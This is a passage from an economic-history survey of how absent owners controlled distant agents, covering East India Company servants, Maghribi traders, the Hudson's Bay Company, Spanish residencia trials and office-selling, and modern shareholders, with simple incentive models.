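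The Dutch Company declined anyway and was dissolved in 1799. Nierstrasz does not think its servants' private trade was the main reason. The English had more capital, stronger support from their government and, after Plassey, the revenue of Bengal. When the English Company limited its bills of exchange, its servants sent their savings home through the Dutch and French companies, which for a time gave these rivals money to buy Indian goods. Cuenca Esteban puts these transfers at about £212,000 a year between 1757 and 1771.

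### Cornwallis pays his officials

The Regulating Act did not stop servants from enriching themselves. In 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the directors, and in 1786 Lord Cornwallis arrived in Calcutta as governor-general. The next year he reported that the Company's representative at Benares was paid 1,000 rupees a month but made nearly 400,000 a year, more than thirty times his salary.

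Cornwallis raised district revenue collectors' salaries to 1,500 rupees a month, about £1,800 a year, and added a commission of around 1 per cent on the revenue they collected. In return, collectors had to give up private trade. Cornwallis left commerce to a separate branch of the service. He also excluded Indians from almost all senior posts because he assumed they were less honest than Europeans, although it was Europeans' conduct that had made the reforms necessary.

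In 1793 Cornwallis fixed the land tax of Bengal permanently. A collector could no longer take a bribe to lower a landholder's assessment, because nobody could change it. But the landholders, not the Company, would now keep any increase in the value of their land forever, as Irish middlemen did until their leases ended.

The high salaries seem to have curbed at least the worst abuses. Cuenca Esteban dates the first effective checks on plunder to the late 1780s, and no later servant made a fortune from presents on the scale of Clive's. Nierstrasz argues that secure official incomes also made servants less interested in the risks of trade. But some still overcharged the Company for supplies, made secret deals with merchants and lent the Company the proceeds of hidden commissions. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (Choi 2016) shows that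 the directors kept pursuing such men in the 19th century, sometimes spending more than they could hope to recover.

Raising its servants' pay did not make the Company solvent, and by the early 1800s its debts had brought it close to bankruptcy. Between 1803 and 1805 the directors sent £4.2 million in silver and gold to India, and the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, diverted it to his wars without taking any for himself. The sum was about seven and a half times the private fortunes that left Bengal in an average year between 1757 and 1784.

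## How did long-distance merchants keep distant agents honest?

The East India Company could dismiss dishonest servants, though by the 1760s few still feared this. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants of the 11th-century Mediterranean, most of them from families of the Maghrib, the Muslim lands west of Egypt. They worked independently in places such as Egypt, Tunisia and Sicily and sent one another goods to sell, so they had no salaried posts to lose.

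Historians know the Maghribi traders from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The congregation kept papers that might contain the name of God, and since nobody sorted them carefully, business letters survived along with prayers. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 818 published documents about the affairs of known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, but 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents.

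An overseas agent could disappear with the goods, report a lower price than he had received, or neglect a merchant's cargo while he sold his own. The merchant could rarely tell which had happened, because prices moved quickly and the agent was weeks away. In about 1051 Khallūf ben Mūsā, in Palermo, sold pepper for Yeshū‘ā ben Isma‘īl of Alexandria at a low price. He later sold his own pepper for more, and a dishonest agent would have given the same account of the two sales. Khallūf had no legal duty to compensate Yeshū‘ā, but he shared the gain with him, even though he planned to do less business with Yeshū‘ā in future.

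### The price of a bad name

Greif thinks Khallūf was protecting his reputation with the other traders. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) describes the Maghribis as a "coalition" whose members shared news about agents. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect the others to refuse to employ him.

A simple model shows how much this threat could save a merchant. Suppose an agent earns a wage of W each period as long as he is honest. If he cheats, he takes *a* instead of his wage, loses the post, and from then on earns *w*, the wage for other work. He gives each period a weight of *d* compared with the one before, which is below 1 because he would rather have money sooner and may not live to earn it. A wage of W for ever is then worth W/(1 − d) to him, so honesty pays if

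W/(1 − d) ≥ a + dw/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives the lowest wage that keeps him honest:

W ≥ (1 − d)a + dw.

If an agent can steal 100, could earn 5 elsewhere and has a *d* of 0.9, the merchant must pay him 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 to keep him honest. But if another merchant would hire him at once for the same wage, he would lose only one period's pay by cheating. The merchant would then have to pay him 100, as much as he could steal, so hiring him would not be worthwhile.

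News of cheating did not have to reach everyone. The next table shows the wage if a known cheat has some chance each period of finding a new employer at the same wage, and then serves that employer honestly.

| Chance per period that a cheat is rehired | Wage that keeps an agent honest |
|---|---|
| None | 14.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 23.05 |
| 1 in 2 | 57.25 |
| Certain | 100.00 |

Each extra 10 percentage points adds 8.55 to the wage. An imperfect boycott is therefore still quite valuable, as long as most merchants ask about an agent before hiring him.

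The simple model leaves out why a merchant who has lost nothing would join the boycott, when a skilled agent whom nobody else wants ought to be cheap. Greif addresses this in his full model by letting each merchant choose among many agents and letting employment end for reasons that neither side controls, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade. He also assumes that all agents are equally willing to cheat, so a past theft is not a sign of bad character.

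Even so, a merchant who cares only about money will avoid a known cheat, because the cheat has less to lose. Suppose outside events end one employment in five each period. An agent with no record of cheating finds another post immediately, while a known cheat never does. With the same figures as before, a wage of 14.5 is enough to keep an agent with no such record honest, but the cheat needs 31.6, since he will probably lose this post before long and has no reputation left to protect.

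This reasoning depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they all expect somebody else to hire the cheat, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and nobody has a reason to turn him away. Greif thinks merchants in 12th-century Genoa were in roughly this position. A Genoese agent who cheated mainly had to fear the man he had cheated and the courts. Greif attributes the difference between the Genoese and the Maghribis to culture, with the Maghribis more collectivist and the Genoese more individualist.

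Greif tests the theory by checking other differences it predicts between Maghribi and Italian traders. Merchants who rely on a shared boycott should prefer agents who are merchants themselves, because other merchants hold such agents' goods and owe them money, and can withhold both. He finds that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sources acted as both merchant and agent, against 21 per cent of the Genoese. Italian families should also have had more reason to pool their capital in lasting firms, which could offer an agent a longer career and so give him more to lose if dismissed. Such firms spread in 13th-century Italy, whereas Maghribi relatives usually kept separate accounts. Both patterns fit the theory, but Genoa and Fustat differed in so many ways that other explanations are possible.

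Most Maghribi agents received no pay, so the model's wage also needs some interpretation. An agent might sell a friend's goods in Palermo while the friend sold his in Fustat. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) reworks Greif's model to include these "formal friendships" and merchants who are unsure whether an agent has cheated. A shunned trader lost other merchants' free services as well as his income from serving them.

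### Courts or gossip?

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected most of this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with overseas agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement, but they think European merchants behaved in much the same way.

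Greif replied that he had argued that courts did little to stop agents from cheating, not that the Maghribis never went to court. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, though two leading traders alone had more than 550 associates. According to Greif, Edwards and Ogilvie had claimed in a 2008 draft that the documents showed widespread use of the courts, and only later argued that too few records survive to judge.

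Their later argument is reasonable in principle, because Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic script and the Geniza was meant for papers in Hebrew letters, so records of lawsuits could have been lost. But many papers in Arabic script ended up there anyway. Greif also points to 105 legal documents about partnerships, involving Maghribis and others. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and at most three of these record a dispute about trade. Of the other 70, which concern local businesses, 22 record a dispute. Lost records alone don't easily explain why disputes are so much rarer in the documents on long-distance trade.

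Still, as Greif himself points out, the number of lawsuits cannot show how much courts mattered. Courts might hear very few cases either because agents feared them and did not cheat, or because merchants saw no point in suing agents the courts had no power over.

In about 1075 Yahūda ben Mūsā ibn Sighmār of Alexandria formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj, who then avoided him for ten years and sent neither accounts nor money. In 1085 Yahūda heard that Abraham was in Fustat, took legal action, and asked a man there to act for him. The Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payment, so even if Yahūda won, Abraham would have had ten years' free use of the money, like the Japanese stewards who withheld rice.

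In another dispute, from around 1040, law and gossip are hard to separate. Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān of Fustat accused Yaḥyā al-Majjānī, his agent in Tunisia, of not sending him the proceeds of a sale. Ya‘qūb had appealed to the court several times without success, and now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. After a power of attorney against Yaḥyā arrived in Tunisia, people there turned on him, and those who owed him money refused to pay.

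Edwards and Ogilvie think the power of attorney concerned a different matter and the unpaid debts belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father. Greif answers that it was all one quarrel and that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's obligations anyway. In either case, a legal document helped spread the accusation, and private traders punished Yaḥyā. The traders had a financial interest in doing so, since each kept money that he owed. Yaḥyā's name later appears on a list of people receiving charity.

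Merchants also remembered who made false accusations. The leader of North Africa's Jews reassured Yaḥyā that Ya‘qūb had made such accusations before and that people knew it. This safeguard mattered because an agent has less reason to be honest if an enemy can ruin his name whether he cheats or not.

Jessica Goldberg, who studied the same letters, takes a position between the two sides. By her figures, which Greif quotes, about 15 per cent of the letters' content discusses how other traders behaved, and only 5 per cent of letters mention legal action. Goldberg's *Making Reputation Work* (2011) concludes that much of the criticism of Greif is valid, but that the business community as a group did help to enforce agreements, in a rather different way from the one he proposed. Goldberg (2012) describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World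 Networks* (2019) uses more than 200 of the letters to explain how a network of traders might have supported their dealings without relying on the state.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif says that the "web of trusted associates" is hardly different from what he meant. In the model, a tight coalition differs from a loose web mainly in how easily a cheat finds new work. If a cheat in a web had a one-in-ten chance of finding work each period, keeping an agent honest would cost 23.05 instead of 14.5, still far below 100.

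### Abūn's letter

Both sides have argued at length over a letter that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to Hayyim of Palermo, a former associate. Somebody had accused Abūn of embezzling money from a "Maghribi elder". He complained that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have". Greif took this as proof that merchants as far away as Sicily had broken with a man who had cheated somebody else.

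Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the accusation had been made in a court of law. In the translation they used, Abūn curses the person who wrote to Hayyim based on what he had heard in the "court" of the head of the Jerusalem academy. Greif points out that Abūn's word was *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. This correction removes their best evidence that a legal case came first. But judges could also sit in a majlis, so the word does not rule out a hearing.

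They also argued that Abūn was in trouble for robbing the government, that the elder may not have been a trader, and that Hayyim was in Alexandria, some 315 miles away, rather than Sicily. Greif is more convincing on the first point, because in the translation they cite Abūn only asks what would happen if such rumours reached the authorities. The distance matters little, because Hayyim had brothers in Sicily and presumably wrote to them.

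The elder's identity is a bigger problem for Greif. To show that the elder was a trader, Greif cites the historian Moshe Gil, who identified him as a Sicilian merchant who had died in Jerusalem. A footnote adds that this merchant was Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim had a strong personal reason to shun Abūn, and his behaviour is not evidence of how uninvolved merchants treated a cheat.

The remaining evidence is Abūn's own complaints. In another letter he wrote that "in these lands" nobody would join him in trading opportunities. Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, reads this as a sign that Abūn was still having difficulty finding partners, and notes that he had little success rebuilding his network even after he cleared his name. The letters are good evidence that news of the charge spread beyond the people concerned and that Abūn believed it had cost him business. They cannot show that other merchants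 had a common understanding to refuse him, and Abūn, who felt wronged, may have exaggerated how many did. If he was innocent, the letters also show that gossip could damage an honest merchant's business for years.

### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, had to control its managers without a community of merchants around them. It bought furs from Indigenous hunters and traders at posts on Hudson Bay, in what is now Canada, and its ships normally came once a year. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies* notes that neither it nor the East India Company could supervise distant employees directly. A manager on the Bay could keep some of the best furs for himself and sell them privately in Europe.

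Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, disagree with historians who had concluded that such slow communication made control impossible. They argue that the company understood the problem and, to reduce it, used employment contracts, systems of control, and a social structure that suited its aims. The company paid salaries, required bonds for good behaviour, searched for hidden furs, and chose its recruits carefully. The East India Company, by contrast, let its servants earn most of their pay through private trade.

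The model shows why it made sense to combine these methods. Suppose a post manager can steal furs worth 100, and the company always finds out eventually and dismisses him, after which he earns 5 a period at home. A bond and a search that recovers some of the furs each reduce his gain from stealing. The last column gives the wage the company would need to pay to keep a manager honest when he is about to leave anyway and so loses nothing by being dismissed.

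| Precaution | Wage needed if he expects to stay | Wage needed in his last season |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only | 14.5 | 100 |
| Dismissal and a bond of 50 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Dismissal and searches that recover 40 | 10.5 | 60 |
| All three | 5.5 | 10 |

Bonds and searches were useful additional safeguards against dishonesty by men in mid-career, but they were almost the only protection against men going home for good, as many in the Bay eventually would. Stephen (2009), in *‘Covenant Servants’*, finds that between 1670 and 1782 the Hudson's Bay Company drew its workers almost entirely from Britain's competitive labour market. It therefore had to offer terms that other employers could not easily beat, and a man it dismissed could look for work among people who had never heard of him.

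Geography made it easier for the company to search for stolen furs. Furs were worth most in Europe, and most of what left the company's posts for Europe travelled on its own ships, which it could search. A Maghribi merchant could not search every boat between Tunisia and Egypt. However, a captain who took a share of the stolen furs could make the company's searches worthless.

In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) built a principal-agent model of the company and calibrated it with figures from its records. Their estimates suggest that dishonest managers could have been a serious problem, but that the company had them under control. This is better evidence than a list of rules because it tests whether the incentives were strong enough to matter. It is still indirect, because the company's records can include the furs that searchers found but not the ones they missed, and a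 model of how a manager ought to have behaved cannot count the missed furs either.

If Carlos and Nicholas are right, distance alone does not explain what happened in Bengal. The Hudson's Bay Company and the East India Company both waited months for news, but managers on Hudson Bay had no chance to take presents from defeated rulers, as managers in Bengal did.

### When the agent can leave

Each of these methods fails under different conditions. A boycott works only if merchants exchange news and the agent still wants their business. In one of the four Maghribi lawsuits, the agent no longer did. Abraham ben Saadya had sent his brother and his son to Fustat with a large stock of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him and seized the goods. The brother escaped, but Abraham's son and another relative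 were caught and died after torture. The brother then recovered the goods by bribery, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court in Fustat to help him get them back. Abraham wrote that all the Maghribis in Egypt knew about it, but a bad reputation among merchants was little threat to his brother, who hoped to make gold.

A high salary deters theft only if the agent expects to keep his post. It does not depend on gossip, because only the employer has to discover the theft. The longer that takes, the weaker the threat of dismissal becomes. In the model, if an agent could steal 100 in each of two seasons before his dismissal, the wage needed to keep him honest would rise from 14.5 to about 23.

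A bond works even in an agent's last season, but only if he or a guarantor has property that a court can reach. Bonds therefore suited a company that hired in Britain better than they would have suited Yahūda, who needed ten years to find his partner. Requiring one also shuts out able men without money or rich friends, as Irish landlords found when they chose agents for their wealth. The agent also has to trust his employer not to accuse him falsely and keep the bond.

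## Did trials and inspections restrain Spain's officials in the Americas?

Long-distance merchants had little control over an agent who was about to go home for good. The Spanish Crown had the same problem with its officials in the Americas, so it put them on trial when their terms ended. The Crown was the absentee owner, and its revenue and authority passed through viceroys, judges of regional high courts (audiencias), treasury officers and the governors of about 330 districts. A district governor, called a corregidor in most of South America and usually an alcalde mayor in Mexico, decided lawsuits and collected the tribute that Indigenous communities owed the king.

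The trial was called a residencia because, until it was over, the official had to reside in the place he had governed. Heredia López (2022), in *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen*, traces it to a 13th-century Castilian law code. The code required judges to provide guarantors who vouched that they would stay for 50 days after leaving office to answer anyone they had harmed. In 1501 the Crown told Nicolás de Ovando, the new governor of the Indies, to try his predecessor, and eventually officials of every rank up to viceroy were subject to the trial.

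### How a residencia worked

*Funcionarios ante la justicia* (Jiménez Pelayo, 2009) examines 22 residencias of 18th-century district governors that came before the audiencia of Guadalajara, in western Mexico. The king, the viceroy or the audiencia appointed the judge. The law discouraged them from choosing the official's successor, but they did so in at least six of the 22 cases. The official on trial paid the judge, in one case seven pesos a day, which would come to 210 pesos over the usual thirty days.

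A crier then announced the trial around the district and invited anyone with a grievance to come forward. The judge questioned witnesses in secret, often 12 Spaniards and 12 Indigenous people, using a list of 15 to 28 questions. These covered bribes, excessive fees, the treatment of Indigenous people, gambling and the burning of fields. He also read the governor's court files and asked the treasury whether the governor owed anything. In the public part of the trial, people could bring their own claims against the governor. The judge then drew up charges, heard the defence and passed sentence, which the audiencia could confirm or change. If a governor had died, his guarantors or heirs had to pay what he owed.

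Cases against higher officials could go to the Council of the Indies in Spain. Álamo Martell (2015) describes one against José Martínez de Salazar, a governor of the Río de la Plata and president of the Buenos Aires audiencia. A local judge ruled first, then the Council judged the case and later heard an appeal. The punishment was severe.

The Crown could also order a visita, an inspection of officials who were still in post. *¿Buenos e rectos jueces?* (Angeli 2013) studies the visita of the Lima audiencia between 1560 and 1563. The inspector, Briviesca de Muñatones, took evidence from hundreds of witnesses and brought 72 charges against the judges. A visita could stop an abuse in progress, but witnesses had to accuse men who still had power over them. A residencia avoided this problem, but it took place only once a term, whereas English reeves had faced auditors every year.

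### Two pesos in Tequila

In 1789 Francisco Cárdenas stood trial as corregidor of Tequila. The town's Indigenous people accused him of seizing all their goods and keeping their title deeds. A legal adviser thought the evidence insufficient and recommended leaving the decision to the audiencia. The townspeople then dropped the complaint. Cárdenas also failed to prove that he had paid 2 pesos, 1 real and 8 grains that he owed the treasury (a peso was 8 reales). Once he said he would pay, the audiencia declared him a good judge.

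| Governor | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miguel de Saldaña, Ahualulco, 1727 | Tribute not paid | Ordered to pay 700 pesos; not absolved |
| Lucas García, Acaponeta, 1728 | 14, including bribery and unpaid tribute | Guilty; jailed |
| Vicente López Pintado, Sombrerete, 1750 | Deputies not presented to the audiencia | Absolved; 10 pesos for each deputy |
| Juan Flores, Sombrerete, 1780s | 21, including excessive fees and ill-treatment | Absolved |
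| Francisco Cárdenas, Tequila, 1789 | Seized goods; small debts | Absolved; just over 2 pesos |

Jiménez Pelayo found the audiencia's final sentence in 17 of the 22 cases. The court absolved 15 of those governors, 13 of them despite accusations. The other two, Saldaña and García, had both failed to hand over tribute. Flores faced 21 charges, mostly about his treatment of the public, and kept his good name. Two convictions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the court protected the king's income more closely than the income of his subjects.

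### Why so many officials were absolved

Some governors probably deserved a favorable verdict. López Pintado had helped set up a mining company and had found food for his district during shortages, and the local church judge and the treasury officers praised him. But a judge who was also the governor's successor had a reason to be lenient, since he would face the same trial in a few years. Heredia López reports that private deals between judges and officials were widespread, and that some officials bought pardons.

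The rules also favoured the defence. Cosme de Mier, the governor of La Barca, persuaded his judge that the first set of witnesses were his enemies, and the judge started over with 24 new witnesses. In Amula, the villagers of San Martín de Copala accused Matías de Villalvazo, who owned an estate next to the village, of taking their land and water and having his servants tie people up and flog them. The judge disregarded the accusations because the villagers had not proved them within the time allowed, and recommended Villalvazo for further posts. The village was still disputing the land with his heirs in the early 19th century.

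Delay also helped officials. Manuel Baamonde resigned as governor of Sayula in 1780, but his residencia began six years later, and he sent a representative instead of attending. The case was still unfinished in 1793, and in 1807 a clerk was trying to collect his fees from Baamonde's guarantor. The guarantee kept someone liable for 27 years, but it did not bring Baamonde back to answer complaints.

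An acquittal was most valuable to an official who wanted another post. Pedro Joseph de Vicuña passed his residencia in Sierra de Pinos, served a second term there, and eventually became corregidor of Zacatecas. An official who meant to make money in one term and go home had reason to fear the trial only if the penalty was large.

### Buying a district

In the 1670s the Crown, short of money for its European wars, began selling district governorships. In the *Introduction* to her book on the practice, Jenny Guardado (2025) counts more than 2,600 posts sold across the empire by 1751, including treasury posts and seats on the audiencias. The average price of a district governorship was about 4,000 pesos, or 16,000 days' wages for an Indigenous labourer. In *Development for Sale*, Guardado (2017) finds that 83 per cent of governors in Peru between 1673 and 1752 had bought their posts.

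The buyer of a governorship normally had five years to recover his money. In principle, the price gave him no extra reason to steal once he had paid it, because the money was spent whether he governed honestly or not. But a buyer who had borrowed the money needed cash quickly, and the highest bidders were likely to be those who expected to take the most. Sales also let merchants choose the districts where their contacts were most useful. The Crown became reluctant to dismiss corrupt governors because it would have had to refund them.

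Historians cited by Guardado estimate that a district could yield its governor between 60,000 and 150,000 pesos. If a governor took 60,000 and faced the same chance of conviction as the men in Guadalajara, 2 in 17, the fine would have to exceed 510,000 pesos to make this unprofitable on average, assuming he had nothing else to lose. Saldaña's penalty was 700 pesos, which a governor taking 60,000 could have treated as a minor business expense.

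The estimate of 60,000 is hard to reconcile with an average price of 4,000, because competing buyers should have bid much more for such a lucrative office. The largest gains may have been confined to a few rich districts, or governors may have had heavy costs of their own. The Crown may also have sold the offices for too little. In any case, it received part of the governors' expected gains in advance, as the Dutch East India Company did when it taxed newly promoted men.

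### Mules, cloth and debt

The most notorious source of these gains was the *repartimiento*, the forced sale of goods to Indigenous communities at inflated prices. Merchants supplied a governor with goods and credit, and he could use his authority as judge and tax collector to make villagers pay for goods they had not asked for. If he received 1,000 mules on credit at 15 pesos each and sold them for 30, he would make 15,000 pesos, nearly four times the average price of a district. His actual profit would be lower because he owed the merchant interest and some villagers would never pay.

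Villagers could complain to the audiencia, but some of its judges shared in the business. *Corruption and the Value of Public Office* (Guardado 2018) cites the memoirs of Viceroy Amat, who described judges profiting from their closeness to the merchants who financed governors. Of the 313 new audiencia judges who took office between 1687 and 1751, 122 had bought their seats.

Residencia judges in Guadalajara made a point of asking about forced sales, but Jiménez Pelayo's table of charges mentions them in only one of the 22 cases, that of Cosme de Mier, who was absolved. The Crown had eventually legalised the trade, which may partly explain this. The Crown had less to lose from forced sales than the villagers did. A governor who overcharged for a mule took nothing directly from the treasury, although a village in debt to him would find it harder to pay its tribute. When forced sales provoked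 a revolt, the local treasury and population bore the cost of suppressing it.

### What the price of an office reveals

Since governors did not record their illegal profits, Guardado's *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018) uses the price of a post to measure what buyers expected to make from it. The prices come from the colonial archive in Seville. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2018), they cover 49 of Peru's 51 provinces between 1673 and 1752.

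Guardado reasons that the Crown was less careful about whom it sold offices to when it was at war in Europe and desperate for money. She therefore compares how prices changed between peace and war in provinces where forced sales were more profitable and where they were less so. She finds that in wartime, prices in the more profitable provinces rose 16 per cent relative to those in the others. Buyers there were also more likely to be men of lower social status, who had less to lose if they displeased the king. Permanent differences between provinces, such as climate, cannot easily explain a gap that opened during European wars.

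Guardado also finds that in the provinces where office prices rose most in wartime, households now consume less, people have had fewer years of schooling and public services are worse. These provinces also had more uprisings while the Crown was selling offices than in the three decades afterwards. A population gap was already visible by 1827, just after independence, so later governments cannot have caused all of the difference.

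This second result is less secure than the first. It compares different provinces, and those where forced sales paid best may have stayed poor for other reasons, including how later governments treated their Indigenous inhabitants. Guardado tested for differences in geography and earlier conditions and found that they did not explain the pattern. But 49 provinces are a small sample, and a high price for an office shows only what the buyer hoped to take. In the *Conclusion* to her book, Guardado (2025) finds that across seven countries, childhood malnutrition and stunting are more common in areas where office-selling had been more intense. The wider sample makes a coincidence less likely, but it still compares places that differed in other ways.

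### Empty ritual or useful restraint?

Many historians have thought the residencia achieved little. Heredia López cites a study of 1,394 trials in Castile between 1558 and 1658, in which the great majority of officials passed, and a bad sentence did not always end a career. García Marín argues that the Crown chose not to be too strict because harsh trials would have alienated its officials and encouraged private vendettas. Tamar Herzog, who studied the residencias of 25 corregidores and 12 audiencia officials in Quito, interprets them as rituals that displayed royal authority and kept the peace. Judges there drew their witnesses almost entirely from the local elite, and members of the public rarely brought claims.

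The defenders of the residencia answer that some officials lost their posts, their money and occasionally their lives because of it, and that it gave people a safe way to complain. In *Ritos de control en el Río de la Plata*, Stringini (2026) studies 13 trials of governors of Buenos Aires and Tucumán. She also treats the trials as political theatre, but finds that peasants, artisans and Indigenous people used them to denounce abuses or to praise a good governor. Some officials resented the trials. The first Count of Revillagigedo, a viceroy of New Spain, complained that they only hindered good government. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his complaint suggests that the trials were more than a harmless ritual.

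Acquittals do not show whether the trials restrained officials, because an official might be acquitted either because fear of the trial had kept him honest or because the judge was friendly. The officials' private fortunes would be better evidence. The residencia of the Marquis of Castelfuerte, viceroy of Peru from 1724 to 1736, confirmed his reputation for honesty, but the historian Alfredo Moreno Cebrián has since studied how he accumulated and laundered money. If wills and notaries' records showed that officials who expected a strict judge went home with smaller fortunes, that would support the trials' defenders. Treasury receipts could show how many of their fines officials paid.

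Office prices provide some evidence that trials restrained officials. The audiencia helped to choose residencia judges and reviewed their sentences, so a buyer who feared the trial should have paid less for a district under a strict audiencia. Guardado tests this in her working paper on the value of office, using the deaths of audiencia judges because their timing was unrelated to the demand for districts. She finds that a 10 per cent rise in the share of Spanish-born career judges lowered prices by 18 per cent on average, or 720 pesos on a post worth 4,000. In *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, she adds that uprisings in Peru were much more likely when judges who had bought their seats dominated the audiencia.

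These results are evidence that supervision was more than ceremony. They do not isolate the effect of the residencia, because the audiencia also heard lawsuits against governors and its judges could be the governors' business partners. They suggest that the residencia's value depended on who reviewed it, and that the Crown weakened this check by selling seats on the audiencias.

The Crown stopped selling offices in 1751, and in the 1780s it began to place the districts under a new rank of provincial governors called intendants. In *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire*, Martinez, Chiovelli and colleagues use the staggered dates of the change to estimate its effects. They find that it considerably increased the Crown's revenue and reduced rebellions by Indigenous people whom officials had exploited. Guardado thinks the reform changed less for the district governors under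 the intendants. It mostly gave them a new title, subdelegate, and left their incentives much as they were, whereas Cornwallis raised his collectors' salaries in Bengal. The intendant of Guadalajara made Cárdenas the subdelegate in Tequila.

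## How much do managers take from the shareholders of modern companies?

The Spanish Crown put its officials on trial one at a time. Most shareholders of a large modern company have never met the managers they have to judge. Their main regular power over these managers is to elect a board of directors. Adam Smith thought such an arrangement could rarely work.

### Smith's case against the joint-stock company

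A partner in an 18th-century firm could lose his whole fortune if it failed, while a shareholder in a joint-stock company could lose only what he had paid for his stock. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith reasoned that this safety attracted people who would never have risked a partnership. Most of them did not try to understand the business and were content with whatever dividend the directors offered. Because the directors managed other people's money, Smith expected them to be as careless with it as a rich man's stewards.

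Smith drew much of his evidence from overseas trade. The South Sea Company could send one ship a year to Spanish America. It reportedly did well on one of ten voyages and lost money on nearly all the rest, while some of its agents were said to have made great fortunes in a single year. It then tried whaling, made a profit on one voyage out of eight, and lost more than £237,000. The Hudson's Bay Company had done better, and Smith thought this was because a few people owned its small capital and could watch it almost as partners would.

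Smith also discussed the East India Company's clerks, in the part of the book called *On Systems of Political Economy*. He thought it foolish to expect men ten thousand miles away to stop trading for themselves because their employers told them to. He expected a ban to give senior employees an excuse to oppress their juniors, and to make private trade secret and more harmful. He blamed the system rather than the men, and suspected that their loudest critics would have behaved no better. If he was right, hiring clerks of better character would not have solved the problem.

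Smith thought joint-stock companies could succeed without a monopoly in only four businesses: banking, insurance, canals and city water supply. All four could follow fixed routines, which left little to the directors' judgement. They were also unusually useful to the public and needed more capital than a partnership could easily raise.

The forecast was wrong. Fleckner (2016) points out in *Adam Smith on the Joint Stock Company* that such companies spread to almost every field in the following decades. He thinks Smith probably exaggerated their weaknesses and did not foresee how technology, new forms of organisation and regulation would help them. But the companies could have succeeded even if their directors remained careless. Suppose a partnership can earn 8 per cent on its capital, and a company large enough to build a railway can earn 12 per cent. If the directors waste 2 percentage points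 of that return, the shareholders still earn 10 per cent, more than the partners.

### Companies without a controlling owner

By the 1920s many American companies had so many shareholders that none could control the board. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made this famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means had published the main figures a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He listed the 200 largest US companies outside finance at the end of 1929, which held nearly half of the country's non-financial corporate wealth, and asked who really had the power to choose each board.

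| Who had ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Someone using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

The legal devices included chains of holding companies and nonvoting shares. A bank controlled Dodge Brothers, a car maker worth $130 million, with less than $2.25 million of voting stock.

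The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case of management control. Its largest shareholder had 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder who could not attend the annual meeting could either not vote or sign a proxy, a form that gave his vote to people the managers had selected. The managers could therefore practically choose their own successors. Shareholders sometimes revolted, and those of the Childs restaurant chain threw out its managers. But when John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, he needed an expensive public campaign, even though he held 14.5 per cent of the votes.

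Means admitted that his figures were rough. He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, and for the rest he used newspaper reports and sometimes general "street knowledge". He usually counted a minority shareholder as having control only if the stake was about 20 per cent or more. When the largest stake was between 5 and 20 per cent, he treated most companies as jointly controlled by the shareholder and the managers. He also counted a company as management-controlled if its controlling stake was held by another company that was run by its managers. This made management control look more common, since the first company did have a large shareholder.

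Later research found more large shareholders than the Pennsylvania Railroad's example would suggest. In 1939 the 20 biggest holdings in each of 200 large US corporations made up nearly a third of the stock on average. In *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, Holderness (2009) found that 96 per cent of a representative sample of public companies had at least one large shareholder, or blockholder, and that blockholders together owned an average of 39 per cent of the stock. He concluded that ownership was about as concentrated in the United States as elsewhere. Becht and DeLong's *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?* had treated the country as an exception.

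Holderness's sample represents public companies of all sizes, while Means studied only very large ones. The blockholder may also be a fund that invests other people's savings. Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz (2022) find that over twenty years, at most a fifth of America's largest firms had an insider, an activist or a non-financial blockholder as their biggest shareholder. Cheffins and Bank, who surveyed the historical literature, accept that the pattern varies but still think the separation of ownership from control is the right starting point for studying US companies. That seems fair for the largest companies. Many of them have a big shareholder, but it is often a fund.

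### Accounts and lawsuits

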